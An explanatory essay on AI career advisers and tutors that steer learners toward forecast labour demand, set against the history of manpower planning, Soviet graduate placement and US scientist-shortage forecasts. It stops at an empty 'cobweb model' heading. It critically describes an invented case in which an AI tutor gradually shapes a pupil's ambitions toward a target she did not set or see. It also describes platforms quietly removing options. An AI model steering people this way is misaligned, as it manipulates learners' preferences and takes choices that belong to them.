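# Risks of AI systems that steer people's development toward predicted needs

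## How a forecast comes to shape a person's education

Governments, schools and companies have long used forecasts of the labour market to guide what people study. A demand forecast estimates how many people with given skills an economy will need. Steering means shaping what someone learns or aims for, whether by advice, ranking, teaching, incentives or the removal of options. In the 1960s several governments used demand forecasts to steer students through manpower planning, which set the number of study places in each field to match the forecast need for workers. AI systems can apply the same idea to a single learner by comparing the learner's record with expected demand and adjusting the advice or lessons they receive. The forecast may be wrong, the learner may lose a say in their own life, and the system may alter what the learner wants until it fits the target. No published study appears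 to have followed learners for many years under an AI system that both forecasts demand and steers them, so the evidence comes from older or narrower cases that partly resemble it.

### One pupil and the loop

Hanna, an invented pupil, is fourteen, draws well and does passably in biology. Her school has given her an AI tutor and an AI career adviser from the same supplier, and both use a forecast of jobs ten years ahead. That forecast could be the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). It projects that nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) will be the fastest-growing occupation, up 41% by 2035, and that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in art and design.

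The adviser compares that forecast with Hanna's profile, which holds her marks, her quiz answers and a log of the careers she has looked up. It ranks nursing first and puts illustration on the third screen. The tutor takes nursing as the goal and gives her ratio problems about drug doses. By sixteen she is quick at dosage arithmetic and has dropped art to make room for chemistry. She enjoys being good at something, and she now tells people she wants to be a nurse. Her new marks and answers go into the profile, which matches nursing better than it did two years earlier, so the adviser recommends nursing more firmly the next time.

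Hanna may well make an excellent nurse. But once she drops art, no more data on her drawing is added to her profile, so the profile cannot show a talent that would have grown with practice. Nobody reading it when she is sixteen could tell whether she was suited to nursing from the start or the software had steered her towards it. If enough pupils take the same advice, enrolments and wages in nursing also change, and the next forecast is based on figures that the last one helped to shift.

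### Four strengths of steering

At its mildest, such a system only gives learners facts about jobs, and they weigh those facts and choose their own target. My Next Move, a public American careers site, works roughly this way, and My Next Move's *External Data Sources* shows that its job-outlook figures have come from the 2025–35 projections since 6 October 2026. O*NET, the federal database of occupations, uses the national projections to identify "Bright Outlook" occupations, which the site marks with a sun icon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises readers to trust the direction and relative size of its projected changes more than the exact values, but the icon doesn't convey that caution. South Korea's labour ministry has gone further, though users still choose their own target. According to Herald Business, its AI service estimates a job seeker's chances of entering their chosen occupation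 and recommends steps to improve them.

Whoever writes the rule for ranking options sets the target. In the United Arab Emirates, that is the state. *“MOHESR” and “MOHRE” Launch “UAE Skills Platform”* (UAE Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research, 2026) describes an AI platform that supports forecasts of labour-market change, keeps a skills profile for each student and helps students select academic tracks that match demand. It serves more than 200,000 students. Among systems in use in 2026, it comes close to Hanna's adviser, though the announcement describes recommendations but no tutor. In the United States, companies do more of the design work. PowerSchool says its Naviance planning software, which now includes AI tools, is in 35% of high schools and has over 8 million student users. *Xello Selected as Wisconsin’s Academic and Career Planning Software* (Wisconsin Department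 of Public Instruction, 2026) announced a single platform for the whole state.

General chatbots also influence students' choices, though they have no official role. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,000 American high-school students by the consultancy EAB. By the end of 2025, 46% were using AI in their college search, up from 26% that spring. A quarter had stopped considering a particular major because of what they found, and 17% were considering a new one. Students who drop a subject on a chatbot's advice have no published forecast to check.

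Adapting what is taught influences a learner more deeply than ranking options does, because the learner sees less of it. Hanna can disagree with a ranked list, but she can't easily notice the lessons she never had. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes teaching systems that adjust difficulty, pace and learning path in real time to a student's performance and needs. The school usually sets the goal of these lessons through its curriculum. In autumn 2025, 54% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they had used a consumer chatbot for schoolwork. In those cases, the company that built the chatbot has a large part in deciding how it helps. Using a jobs forecast to set the goal of the lessons, as Hanna's tutor does, appears to be only a proposal so far.

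Removing options steers learners without giving them anything to refuse, and a company can do it quietly. *Future Shock* (Kim, 2026), a report on career guidance for the think tank FutureEd, describes Futre.me, a platform where pupils can explore more than 800 careers. Its database leaves out jobs that do not pay a living wage and jobs that school leaders would find inappropriate, such as bartending. Few parents would object, and pupils can still learn about these jobs elsewhere. States can restrict options more forcefully. Poland's 2026 forecast of labour demand influences the funding of vocational schools and employers, according to the Educational Research Institute's *The labour demand forecast for vocational education professions*. This can shrink a course without banning it. China required its universities to adjust 20% of their degree programmes by 2025, according to Sixth Tone's *China's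 Higher Ed Reform Pivots From Old Majors to New Tech*.

Cyprus Mail's *CySKILLS–AI project will aim to align education with future job market* (2026) describes a planned system with separate AI agents for forecasting and for career pathways, and a dashboard for students. The project runs for 36 months, until March 2029. According to the same article, computing skills turn over every 12 to 18 months, so the project will last at least twice as long as one cycle.

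### The student digital twin

Engineers use a "digital twin", a virtual model of a real system such as a factory, to try out changes. A stream of data keeps the model up to date. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) proposes a digital twin for every university student, covering marks, study habits, career interests, finances and readiness for work. Its purpose would be to simulate what happens if the student repeats a course with tutoring, takes an internship or switches to one major or another. The student and an adviser would compare several simulated futures and choose among them together.

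Students now tend to pick a major and then look into careers. Under Dutta's proposal, a student could instead start with a career, such as healthcare data scientist, and software would work backward from it. The software would look up the required skills in a catalogue such as O*NET, which classifies roughly a thousand occupations. A language model would extract skills from job descriptions and compare them with what each course teaches. The student would get a sequence of courses, internships and certificates to close the skill gaps, along with other routes to the same job.

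So far the student sets the target, but Dutta also wants the twin to predict where a given student is most likely to succeed, which means ranking the options. It might, for example, point a student struggling in engineering towards information systems or health informatics because similar students did well there. Tracking, the sorting of pupils into separate schools, classes or curricula by measured or expected ability, has a bad history in American schools, and Dutta warns that a twin that nudged first-generation students out of engineering would be "algorithmic tracking with a friendlier interface". Dutta proposes that recommendations should widen the options and that the student should decide.

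Dutta also acknowledges that every simulated future is a claim that a particular action will cause a particular outcome. A model can predict dropout accurately without showing a college what to do about it, because the best predictors, such as earlier grades, are often things the college cannot change. Dutta asks for experiments to support the simulations and concedes that the existing evidence is thin, with much of it correlational and reported by the institutions themselves. The student twin is still a proposal, as is the rival design in *A Conceptual Architecture for Educational Digital Twins Supporting AI Literacy* (2026), which sketches scenarios of use.

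Dutta's list of failure modes omits crowding, the fall in each person's prospects when many are directed to the same field or vacancy. A twin of this kind tests one student's choices against a fixed labour market. If ten thousand twins use the same forecast, recommendations that are each sensible alone may together send too many students into the same field.

### The case for steering

Because training takes years, a pupil who chooses subjects at fifteen may not look for a first professional job until twenty-three, and somebody has to guess what the job market will be like by then. Ignoring forecasts means assuming that it will look the way it does now. Early choices also tend to last. Kim cites a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research study that found workers who start in one field are likely to be in the same or a closely related field twenty years later.

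Young people are also poor judges of where their studies lead. Conlon and Patel (2023), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, compared the careers that about nine million American first-year students expected, in surveys between 1976 and 2015, with the jobs that graduates of the same generations later held. About 11% of the students expected to become doctors, but under 3% of the graduates did. The table shows wide gaps within single subjects.

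| Intended major | Expected career | Share of students expecting it | Share of graduates in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Artist | 65% | 17% |
| Biology | Doctor | 60–63% | 23% |
| Psychology | Counsellor | 62% | 21% |
| Communications or journalism | Writer or journalist | 42% | 4% |

Conlon and Patel attribute this to stereotyping. A major's stereotypical career is the one whose share among that major's graduates is highest relative to its share among everyone else. People associate biology with doctors because few doctors studied anything else. Many biology graduates work in business, but so do many people who studied other subjects. Overconfidence could have produced the same pattern, so Conlon and Patel asked first-year students at Ohio State University about other people's careers and about majors other than their own, and the errors persisted.

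The researchers then gave some of the students the true figures. Among those considering a risky major (one with a rare stereotypical career and poorly paid alternatives) who had overestimated their chances, intentions shifted by about seven percentage points. The effect on the courses they later took was less certain. This is good evidence for informing students, at least in small amounts. It is weaker evidence for stronger kinds of steering and no direct evidence for forecasting, since the students received statistics about careers that people already had.

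Advice is scarce, especially for pupils whose families are least able to provide it themselves. Kim reports that American schools averaged 372 pupils per counsellor in 2025, against a recommended 250, and that low-income pupils and pupils of colour are the least likely to have access to one. The head of a philanthropy in St. Louis told her of pupils who wanted to be lawyers but did not know they would have to go to law school. Software could help with that, but it may not first reach the pupils who need it most. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), a survey of 3,000 American teenagers, found that those at private schools and those with college-educated parents used AI most often and in the most varied ways.

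Pupils without an AI adviser are also steered by parents, by schools that push everyone towards college, and by social media. In a 2025 poll that Kim cites, nearly half of Generation Z respondents named professional content creator as their ideal career. More than half of the people who do such work earn under $15,000 a year from it. Sociologists have found that even at elite universities, a majority of graduates end up in finance, technology and consulting jobs that they did not want when they arrived. An AI adviser that draws on wage data and can explain its reasons could be an improvement on these influences.

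Kim reports that no one has rigorously evaluated the existing AI platforms, so their effects are not yet known. The encouraging numbers in her report come instead from OneGoal, a programme in which trained teachers advise the same group of pupils for three years. A University of Chicago evaluation found that participants were 20 percentage points more likely to enrol in college within six months of leaving school. In *Schools Are Expanding Career Ed* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), Kim says that software can supply the information but that pupils need a one-to-one relationship with a counsellor to think through the options.

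### Three risks

The forecast may be wrong. The US employment projections for 2024–34, as listed in ACTE's *BLS Releases 2024-34 Employment Projections* (2025), showed jobs for wind turbine technicians growing by 50% over the decade. In the edition published a year later the figure was 29.5%, so a pupil who signed up for a two-year course because of the first number would have seen it fall before finishing. Job prospects can also worsen well after people have carefully chosen a subject. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that employment among new graduates of the majors most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%.

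The learner may lose a say in their own life. In the case of children, philosophers discuss this as the right to an open future, meaning a child's claim to reach adulthood with a range of lives still open to them. Chawla, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI4CAREER*, worry that predictive labels may too early narrow what pupils see as possible, and they argue that career software should expand the options and not predict "fit".

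An AI system's actions may change what the learner wants, an effect called preference influence. Hanna's ambition to become a nurse may be an example. Every good teacher changes what pupils want, so influence is not objectionable in itself, but it becomes objectionable when it serves a target the pupil did not set and cannot see.

These problems can occur separately. If the forecast for nurses is exactly right and Hanna's school enrols her in nursing without asking, she will have a job, but the school will have made a decision that was hers. If she studies the figures, talks to her parents and freely picks wind power the year before the projection drops, she will have made her own choice using a forecast that proved wrong. Or she may freely choose a career on a sound forecast, but want it only because two years of lessons led her to want it. A more accurate model would help only in the wind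 power case.

Forecasts about people are also difficult because people act on them, which can make a forecast come true or prove it false. In Dutta's example of a self-fulfilling forecast, a low prediction for a student reduces the support the student receives, the student fails, and the prediction counts as correct. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a predicted shortage of workers draws too many entrants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects solar installers and wind technicians, two of the fastest-growing occupations in the country, to add fewer than 15,000 jobs between them by 2035. If one in a hundred of Naviance's 8 million students trained for either trade, 80,000 people would compete for those jobs. Retirements and departures would open more places, so the competition would be milder than these figures imply, but the forecast of plentiful work would still have helped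 make itself false. A forecaster who judged models only by accuracy would keep the one that contributed to the student's failure and discard the one whose solar forecast was right until people acted on it.

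## The Mediterranean Regional Project and Soviet planning of graduates

In 1961 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly Western market economies, set up the Mediterranean Regional Project for Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Planners started from an economic growth target for each country and worked out how much schooling that growth would require over the next fifteen years. Kelly (1963), in *Mediterranean Project of OECD*, described the project as an international experiment in educational planning. The planners steered pupils by recommending how many places governments should pay for at each level and in each type of education, rather than by advising pupils individually.

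The case for giving this job to the state was that firms train fewer people than the country would benefit from, because a firm can lose the money it spends on training when the worker leaves for a competitor. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan had called training a poor investment for a private firm but the best one for the state, and *Development and Education*, published in Past & Present, presents the OECD project as an application of that idea. Around 1960 other economists were also arguing that education raises a country's output, much as machinery does. *Manpower forecasting and modelling replacement demand* (Willems, 1996) traces educational planning to this theory of human capital. If schooling was an input to production, planners could try to calculate how much of it a growth target required.

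### From a growth target to a number of places

Their method, the manpower-requirements approach, came from the United States. According to Hughes (1994), in *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics developed it in the 1950s and used its forecasts mainly for careers guidance. Herbert Parnes adapted it to planning in a 1962 handbook for the OECD. The core of his procedure runs as follows:

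1. Set a target for each sector's output in the final year.
2. Divide the target by the expected output per worker, which gives the number of workers the sector will need.
3. Multiply that number by each occupation's share of the sector's workforce, and add up the results across sectors.
4. Convert occupations into qualifications, using the mix of schooling among the people in each occupation.
5. Estimate how many qualified people the country will have anyway, after deaths, retirements and other departures.
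6. Treat the gap as the number of extra graduates to train, and work back from it to enrolments, teachers, buildings and annual budgets.

A separate forecast of the population, and of the share of people who work, put a ceiling on the total.

Much of the guesswork lay in the third and fourth steps. To estimate an occupation's future share of a sector, planners could extend past trends, copy the staffing of richer countries and more modern firms, or apply fixed ratios, as they did for teachers and doctors. For qualifications, Parnes suggested using the current mix, though he admitted that this treats the current mix as the best one, which it generally is not. He also wrote that estimating requirements was "not the same as forecasting future demand in the market sense". The estimate was the number of workers a country would need to hit its target, whether or not any employer would pay to hire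 them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical sector has 100,000 workers, and 3% of them, or 3,000, are engineers. The government wants output to rise by 60% in ten years and expects output per worker to rise by 20%. The sector will then need 100,000 × 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or about 133,300 workers, of whom 3%, or 4,000, will be engineers. A fifth of today's engineers will retire, leaving 2,400, so the government pays to train 1,600 more.

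Suppose everything goes to plan except that productivity rises by 40%. The sector reaches its output target with about 114,300 workers, including 3,429 engineers. Only 1,029 of those engineers need to be new, so the government has trained about 56% more new engineers than the sector needs.

In symbols, if $S$ is the present number of engineers, $Y$ and $P$ are final output and productivity as multiples of today's, and $r$ is the share who retire, the number to train is

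$$T = S\left(\frac{Y}{P} - (1 - r)\right)$$

The forecast of 4,000 engineers was only 17% too high, but the percentage error grows when the planner subtracts the 2,400 engineers who are staying on. The surplus is still 571, but it is now measured against the 1,029 recruits needed instead of the 3,429 engineers needed in total. The fewer people retire, the larger the percentage error becomes. If a tenth had retired instead of a fifth, the same mistake about productivity would have produced 78% too many graduates. Errors in the output target or the share of engineers grow in the same way.

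### How the forecasts fared

The economist Robinson Hollister evaluated the project for the OECD in 1967. He found that nobody could show the plans had changed anything, because nobody knew how many pupils would have enrolled without them. He then examined why a country's requirements for educated workers change. The labour force can grow, the mix of jobs can shift, or employers can start hiring people with more schooling for the same jobs. According to Willems, the rise in schooling within jobs seemed to matter most, and Parnes's method had little basis for predicting it beyond the current mix of schooling in each job.

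Hollister's finding also has two possible explanations. The jobs may have become more demanding, in which case it made sense to forecast requirements. Or schools may have produced more graduates for unrelated reasons, and employers hired them because they were available. In that case, the planners would have mistaken an effect of the larger supply of graduates for a need for more of them.

*The Practice of Manpower Forecasting* (1973), edited by Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug, reviewed national forecasts in eight countries, including Canada, France, India and Nigeria. Ahamad and Blaug pointed out that planners need long forecasts because education takes years, but forecasts become less accurate as they get longer. The usual compromise is a medium-term forecast, which is too short for a pupil choosing school subjects.

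Hughes later gathered evaluations from four countries. The errors below are the average gap between forecast and actual employment in an occupation, as a percentage of the actual figure.

| Country and period | Occupational groups | Average error | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960–75 | 9 | 6% | −7% to +10% |
| United States, 1960–75 | 76 | 21% | −43% to +136% |
| United States, 1980–90 | 8 | 9% | −22% to +16% |
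| United States, 1980–90 | 131 | 21% | −97% to +56% |
| France, 1966–70 | 16 | 6% | −15% to +9% |
| France, 1966–70 | 105 | 10% | −63% to +21% |
| Canada, 1986–92 | 20 | 7% | −26% to +44% |
| Canada, 1986–92 | 79 | 12% | −47% to +25% |
| Netherlands, 1987–92 | 73 | 23% | −75% to +138% |

Forecasters often treat an average error below 10% as acceptable. By that standard, the forecasts did well for broad occupational groups but mostly failed for detailed ones. The averages weight small and large occupations equally, which may make the detailed forecasts look worse than they were. However, evaluators could score only 76 of the 162 occupations in the American forecast for 1960–75 because the census had changed its classification.

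The 10% standard is too lenient for planning study places. In the invented sector, a forecast of no change in the number of engineers would have been only 12.5% off. A forecast 21% too high, the typical size of error for detailed American occupations, would have led the government to train 70% too many engineers.

Australian figures show how errors grow over time. In *Labour Market Forecasting, Reliability and Workforce Development*, Meagher and Pang (2011) tested forecasts from an economy-wide model built at their own research centre. They weighted the errors by employment so that small occupations could not distort the average. For 340 occupations, the average error of the 2001–02 forecast rose from 8% after one year to 20% after eight. For nine broad occupational groups, it rose from 2% to 9%.

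Meagher and Pang also compared the model with simpler trend lines. Over eight years, the model's average error for 158 industries was about 16%, compared with 20% for the best trend line. The model was more accurate, at least for industries, but a planner who used it would still have faced large errors.

Some forecasts, including French and West German ones, were wrong because of events that past trends did not predict, such as the oil shock of the early 1970s. France's planning commission left occupational projections out of its 1981–85 plan. In *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries* (1993), Hughes describes how the German federal institute for employment research switched to outlining a range of possible futures and stressed that its projections were not suitable for guiding individual choices.

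### Wages, substitution and the rate of return

The education economists Blaug and George Psacharopoulos thought the method would have failed even with better figures, because it leaves out wages. Fixing the share of engineers at 3%, as in the example, is a bit like fixing the number of wheels per car. But when engineers are scarce, their pay tends to rise. Employers then promote technicians, retrain people from neighbouring fields or change how they work, and more students choose engineering. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Using fixed shares amounts to assuming that this elasticity is zero.

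The critics also objected that planners confused needs with demand. A government may need 4,000 engineers to reach its target. If it misses the target, firms may want to hire only 3,000, and the remaining graduates have to look for other work. Parnes had warned that his figures were conditional on the target, but a student who enrolled because of them still bore the risk that the target would be missed.

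The importance of this critique depends on how fast labour markets adjust. If wages and employers respond within a year or two, planners have little to do. Hughes thought the response was weak, and cited a survey of manufacturing studies from developing countries in which the average elasticity was 0.95. That figure is well above zero, and it is only indirect evidence because it covers production inputs in general rather than engineers and technicians specifically.

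Business surveys are better evidence of slow adjustment. Hughes reports that an index of employers' recruitment difficulties in the European Community rose from 2 in 1982 to 9 in 1990, even though the number of unemployed people barely changed, from about 13 million to 12.5 million. The surveys still call for some caution, because employers who report shortages may be hoping that somebody else will pay for the training.

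The critics proposed using the rate of return to plan education instead. An analyst adds up what a course costs, including the wages students give up while they study, and compares it with the extra earnings of people who took it. Suppose a course costs 40,000 euros and raises pay by 4,000 euros a year for forty years. The return is a little under 10% a year. If the state could earn only 5% on other investments, it should expand the course. This method doesn't require guessing how many engineers a factory will need in ten years, and it still works when employers can substitute one kind of worker for another, because wages already reflect that.

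The method has its own weakness because it relies on the lifetime earnings of people who trained years ago, and today's students will sell their skills in a different market. If many of them follow today's wages into the same field, they can drive those wages down by the time they graduate, which economists call a cobweb cycle. A high return indicates that a government should add places, but not how many. Hughes also found that analysts in most countries could calculate returns only for very broad categories, such as secondary or vocational education. They could tell a minister something about universities in general but almost nothing about mechanical engineers.

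### Compulsory placement in the Soviet Union

The OECD's planning ended at graduation, while Soviet planners also assigned graduates to jobs. According to Novikov's *Berufseingliederung der Hochschulabsolventen in der Sowjetunion*, the Soviet system rested on the same manpower approach. *How Soviet people got a job*, from Gateway to Russia, dates the system to 1933. It covered "specialists", meaning graduates of universities, institutes and technical colleges. Most other workers could choose their employer, and planners used higher wages to draw them to heavy industry and remote regions.

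*The National Politics of Labor Policy* (Grossman, 1977), a conference paper by an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, describes how the Soviet Union placed graduates in jobs under a 1968 decree. The republics drew up a plan for distributing graduates, which the central planning authorities in Moscow coordinated and approved. Each college then received a list of enterprises and the specialists each was due. At least four months before graduation, a commission chaired by the college's director matched students to the posts. Its members included people from the relevant ministry, the Communist Party and the party's youth league. Graduates had to stay in the assigned job for three years. Managers could not hire a recent graduate who lacked the right papers, and they needed permission from higher authorities to dismiss any recent graduate.

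The system gave a job to every full-time graduate who wanted one and sent staff to places that few people would have chosen. The number of graduates subject to placement rose from about 524,000 in 1955 to nearly 1.2 million in 1975. Placement was less impersonal in practice than the decree suggests. Horie (堀江) found from teachers' recollections and placement records that supervisors and students agreed on postings from a limited list of firms. Students often already knew the workplace and its staff from practical training during their course.

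For years, a graduate in the wrong post apparently could not move during the three-year duty, even within the same plant. The mismatches were serious enough that in July 1972 the government introduced a probationary year, so that managers could find out what a new graduate was good at. Reiter (2006), in *The Missing Link*, concludes that the careers that officials expected each type of schooling to lead to did not fit the economy's need for workers, and that individuals did much of the matching themselves, informally.

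Planners could also create a glut by changing the schools. The government added an eleventh year to general schooling in 1958 and dropped it in 1966, so two year groups left school at once. About 2.6 million school-leavers competed for fewer than half a million full-time places in higher education. General school-leavers had no compulsory postings, so the government ordered enterprises to take on young people in numbers equal to between 0.5% and 10% of their payroll. The glut arose because one part of the state changed the supply of young people faster than another part could find work for them, not because a forecast was wrong.

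Graduates had several ways to avoid a posting. The commission could let some find their own jobs, and in 1975 about 15% of those subject to placement had this permission. Officially, it was mainly for disabled people, pregnant women and the spouses of officers or of other posted specialists. Grossman notes that in the earlier years a graduate with "little promise or pull" ended up in a low-priority industry in a bleak region, which implies that pull helped. Evening and correspondence students did not have to accept a post. As part-time courses grew, the share of new specialists under compulsory placement fell from 83% in 1955 to 63% in 1975, whether or not students chose these courses to avoid placement.

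Belarus revived the system in 1997, six years after the Soviet Union broke up. Times Higher Education reported that the aim was to fill unpopular jobs, particularly for doctors, nurses and teachers in areas affected by fallout from Chernobyl. Graduates who refuse a posting or leave early must repay the cost of their studies. In its article *The lure of marrying a man from Minsk*, a student says that marrying someone from the capital is a popular way to avoid an unwanted posting. She estimated that about 70% of Minsk students had managed to stay there. Another student was considering giving up her diploma because accepting it could mean teaching for two years in her small home town in the Vitebsk region.

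Petrova and Sitnikova (2025) found that young Russians saw help with finding an employer and getting a first contract as a benefit of assigning graduates to jobs. But the respondents objected to commitments of three to five years, and said they wanted flexible hours and expected to change jobs often.

### Forecasts as information

By the 1980s most forecasters in market economies had given up on setting student numbers and were publishing their forecasts for anyone to use. In *Manpower planning in a market economy with labor market signals*, Van Adams, Middleton and Ziderman recommended a similar change for formerly communist countries. They wanted planners to become labour market analysts, whose work would guide private training decisions and help governments choose what to fund.

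In *Employment outlooks*, Neugart and Schömann (2002) make the fullest case for this use of forecasts. They answer Psacharopoulos by arguing that wages are a poor guide to future shortages because they also serve other purposes. Firms may pay above the market rate to get more effort from their staff, or defer part of a young worker's pay as a reward for staying. Unions and employers also often fix rates for a year or two at a time. A shortage can therefore last a long time before it affects pay.

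Information about the future is also expensive for one person to collect, so students use a simple rule, such as assuming that today's good jobs will still be good when they graduate. Enrolments swing as a result. Neugart and Schömann treat forecasts as a public good, worth paying for once and giving to everybody. They want forecasts to provide broad guidance, above all in fields with long training such as medicine, teaching and engineering. They don't expect forecasts to end the swings, and they warn against treating any figure as a precise prediction.

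Their case is weak on the level of detail. They ask for forecasts that are "sufficiently disaggregated" to help individuals choose, but they also want forecasters to keep to fairly large groups of occupations, because those results are more trustworthy. The record in the table supports that reason. But Hanna, the invented pupil, is choosing between nursing and illustration, and a sound forecast for "professional and technical workers" would not help her choose.

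Dutch forecasters tried to get round this by publishing words instead of numbers. The research centre in Maastricht that makes the national forecasts rates the prospects in each field as poor, moderate, reasonable or good. Hughes reports that one of the centre's own researchers judged these ratings for different subjects of study "strikingly accurate". Yet the centre's numerical forecasts for occupations over much the same period had an average error of 23%, the highest in the table. Both results can be true because a rating only has to put a field in the right one of four categories. That may be enough for a pupil, but a college deciding how many lecturers to hire needs the number.

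Some Australian critics went further and wanted to drop detailed forecasts and rely instead on graduate surveys, local employers and special studies of occupations that require long training. Meagher and Pang replied that nobody had tested how well these alternatives predict. A committee that divides a training budget acts on some view of the future, and outsiders can check that view only if it is written down. Meagher and Pang were defending their own product, but this is a good reason to publish forecasts and score them afterwards, though a weaker reason to let forecasts set student numbers.

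Conlon and Patel's experiment suggests that information can change what students intend to study. A forecast offered as information also leaves the decision to the student, who can weigh it against things no planner knows, such as how much she would mind moving to another city. Offering forecasts this way does not remove the danger of crowding.

### What better data and machine learning could mend

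Many of the old forecasts failed because of poor data. In the early 1990s, forecasters in most OECD countries still had only two or three censuses from which to estimate a trend. Even in Australia, which surveyed its labour force regularly, sampling error was large. Meagher and Pang calculated that two equally plausible readings of the survey would differ by about 7% on average across 340 occupations, nearly as large as the one-year forecast's error. Payroll records and online job advertisements provide far richer data, from which software can extract the tasks and qualifications a job involves. Machine learning could also use people's moves between occupations to estimate substitution, for which Parnes had to assume fixed shares.

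More frequent updating would also help, but the corrections can be abrupt. In the invented sector, suppose the government trains 160 engineers a year and discovers after four years that productivity is growing faster than planned. It has trained 640 and needs only 389 more, or about 65 a year, so it has to cut the intake by about 60% at once. The country ends up with the right number of engineers, but the cut harms the pupils who were preparing to apply that year and the colleges that had hired staff to teach them.

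The American record is a reason not to expect much from better forecasting methods. The average error for detailed occupations was 21% for 1960–75, 22% for 1970–80 and 21% for 1980–90. Hughes sees some progress in this because the last forecast covered more occupations, but it also looked ahead only ten years, compared with fifteen for the first. Hughes suggests that the economy may have become harder to predict at the same rate as forecasters improved their methods.

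More data would not have helped much in forecasting events that had no precedent. Employment in Australian computer services jumped from 121,000 to 164,000 in a single year around the turn of the millennium. The forecasters had underestimated this surge, which Meagher and Pang attribute to fear of the Y2K bug. Although the date was known in advance, nothing in the employment figures could have been used to predict the surge.

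More data would not solve Hollister's puzzle either. Millions of records showing that employers now hire graduates for jobs that school-leavers used to do cannot show whether the jobs changed or more graduates were available. To tell the difference, researchers would need cases in which schooling expanded for reasons unrelated to employers. A system trained only on hiring records could treat the rising level of schooling as a job requirement and advise pupils to stay in education longer. Their extra qualifications would then appear in the next set of records.

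A model also cannot determine what the target should be. The target of a 60% rise in output was a political decision, and a government that preferred slower growth and more nurses would need a different plan. In the Soviet case, better matching might well have prevented many of the wrong postings that the probationary year was meant to catch. It would have been less help to the student in Minsk who was ready to give up her diploma. The forecast behind her posting may have been sound, since the school in her home town presumably did need a teacher.

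## Forecast shortages of engineers and programmers in the United States

Forecasts of shortages affected how many people trained in the United States, even though no commission matched graduates to jobs and no ministry fixed the number of engineering places. This was in part because students and Congress read the forecasts. In April 1987 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, sent a study called "The Science and Engineering Pipeline" to more than 2,000 people. In *NSF Review*, Wells (1992) traced the study's history for Congress's auditing office. NSF analysts had projected that colleges would fall short by 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, though it was another version of the figure, 675,000, that became famous.

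### A shortage calculated without employers

Mervis (1991), in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, explained how the NSF analyst Peter House had reached that number. The college-age population had peaked in the early 1980s and was due to shrink for most of the 1990s. House assumed that a steady share of it, historically 4% to 5%, would go on earning science and engineering degrees. As a stand-in for future demand, he took the number of science graduates in 1984–86, which was a record. In simplified form,

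$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_t \left(G - sN_t\right)$$

where $G$ is the yearly number of graduates in 1984–86, $N_t$ is the size of the college-age group in year $t$, and $s$ is the share who graduate in science or engineering. Spread over two decades, 675,000 comes to about 34,000 graduates a year.

This formula left out employers' demand for scientists, so it would have produced the same shortfall even if every firm and university had stopped hiring them. The manpower planners of the 1960s had at least started from a target for output. House told an NSF advisory panel that his staff had resisted requests to estimate demand separately because they thought the numbers were too weak.

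The figure nevertheless appeared in a 1990 federal law as a reason to spend more on science education. House and a colleague wrote that the figure had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double the NSF's budget. The agency's chief lobbyist denied that anyone had tied the number to budget requests, but he conceded it had probably been useful.

A congressional subcommittee began investigating in 1991 and held a hearing the following April. West (1992), in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*, reported testimony that the shortage had never appeared and that many fields had a surplus. House answered that he had described a hypothetical situation and had never meant to forecast actual supply and demand. The NSF had given Congress the names of nine people it said had reviewed the study. When Wells and his colleagues contacted them, eight said they had given no formal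 comments, and the ninth could not remember. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum notes that the investigators also found evidence that the NSF's own workforce experts had strong doubts.

The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) explained why the related forecasts for people with doctorates had failed. The forecasters had not foreseen a recession, the fall in defence spending after the Cold War, or the end of compulsory retirement, which kept older professors in their posts. They had left out wages, as the manpower planners had, and also immigration and moves between fields.

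### How a forecast can add to a surplus

According to the committee, many young people who entered graduate school in the late 1980s expecting a welcoming job market were "sorely disappointed". The committee did not estimate how many had enrolled because of the forecasts. A forecast can also add to a surplus without any student reading it, if it leads to a larger research budget. Research grants pay for doctoral students to work in laboratories, so a larger budget creates more places for them.

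In congressional testimony, Teitelbaum (2007) described simulations of this process by Charles Goldman and William Massy. Goldman and Massy found that university departments admit doctoral students according to their own needs, with little regard for the job market. When research funding in the simulation grew by 2% a year for five years and then levelled off, employment of new PhDs rose briefly and then fell. If the famous number helped win research funding, it may have enlarged the surplus in this way.

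Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.3 billion in 2003, and laboratories took on more doctoral students and junior researchers. When the growth stopped, these people were competing for grants themselves, and success rates fell below their level before the doubling. Low success rates among grant applicants, rather than a forecast shortage, had prompted the increase, but the effect on young scientists was much the same as that of a shortage forecast.

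Teitelbaum's book *Falling Behind?* describes five cycles since the Second World War, each lasting ten to twenty years, in which an alarm about shortages led to a boom in training and then a bust. The book relies on case studies, and Ivanchev (2019) notes in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply* that it has little quantitative analysis. The book makes a good case that the pattern recurs, but it can't show how large each bust would have been without the alarm.

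Teitelbaum also warned that a false forecast of a shortage could eventually cause a real one. Officials respond by training more scientists, whose careers suffer from the surplus. Talented students notice and choose medicine or business instead, which may leave a later generation of employers short of scientists. The presidential science adviser Allan Bromley had worried about such swings in 1991. "The smart ones see these numbers and go where there are projected shortages," he told Mervis.

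### The cobweb model

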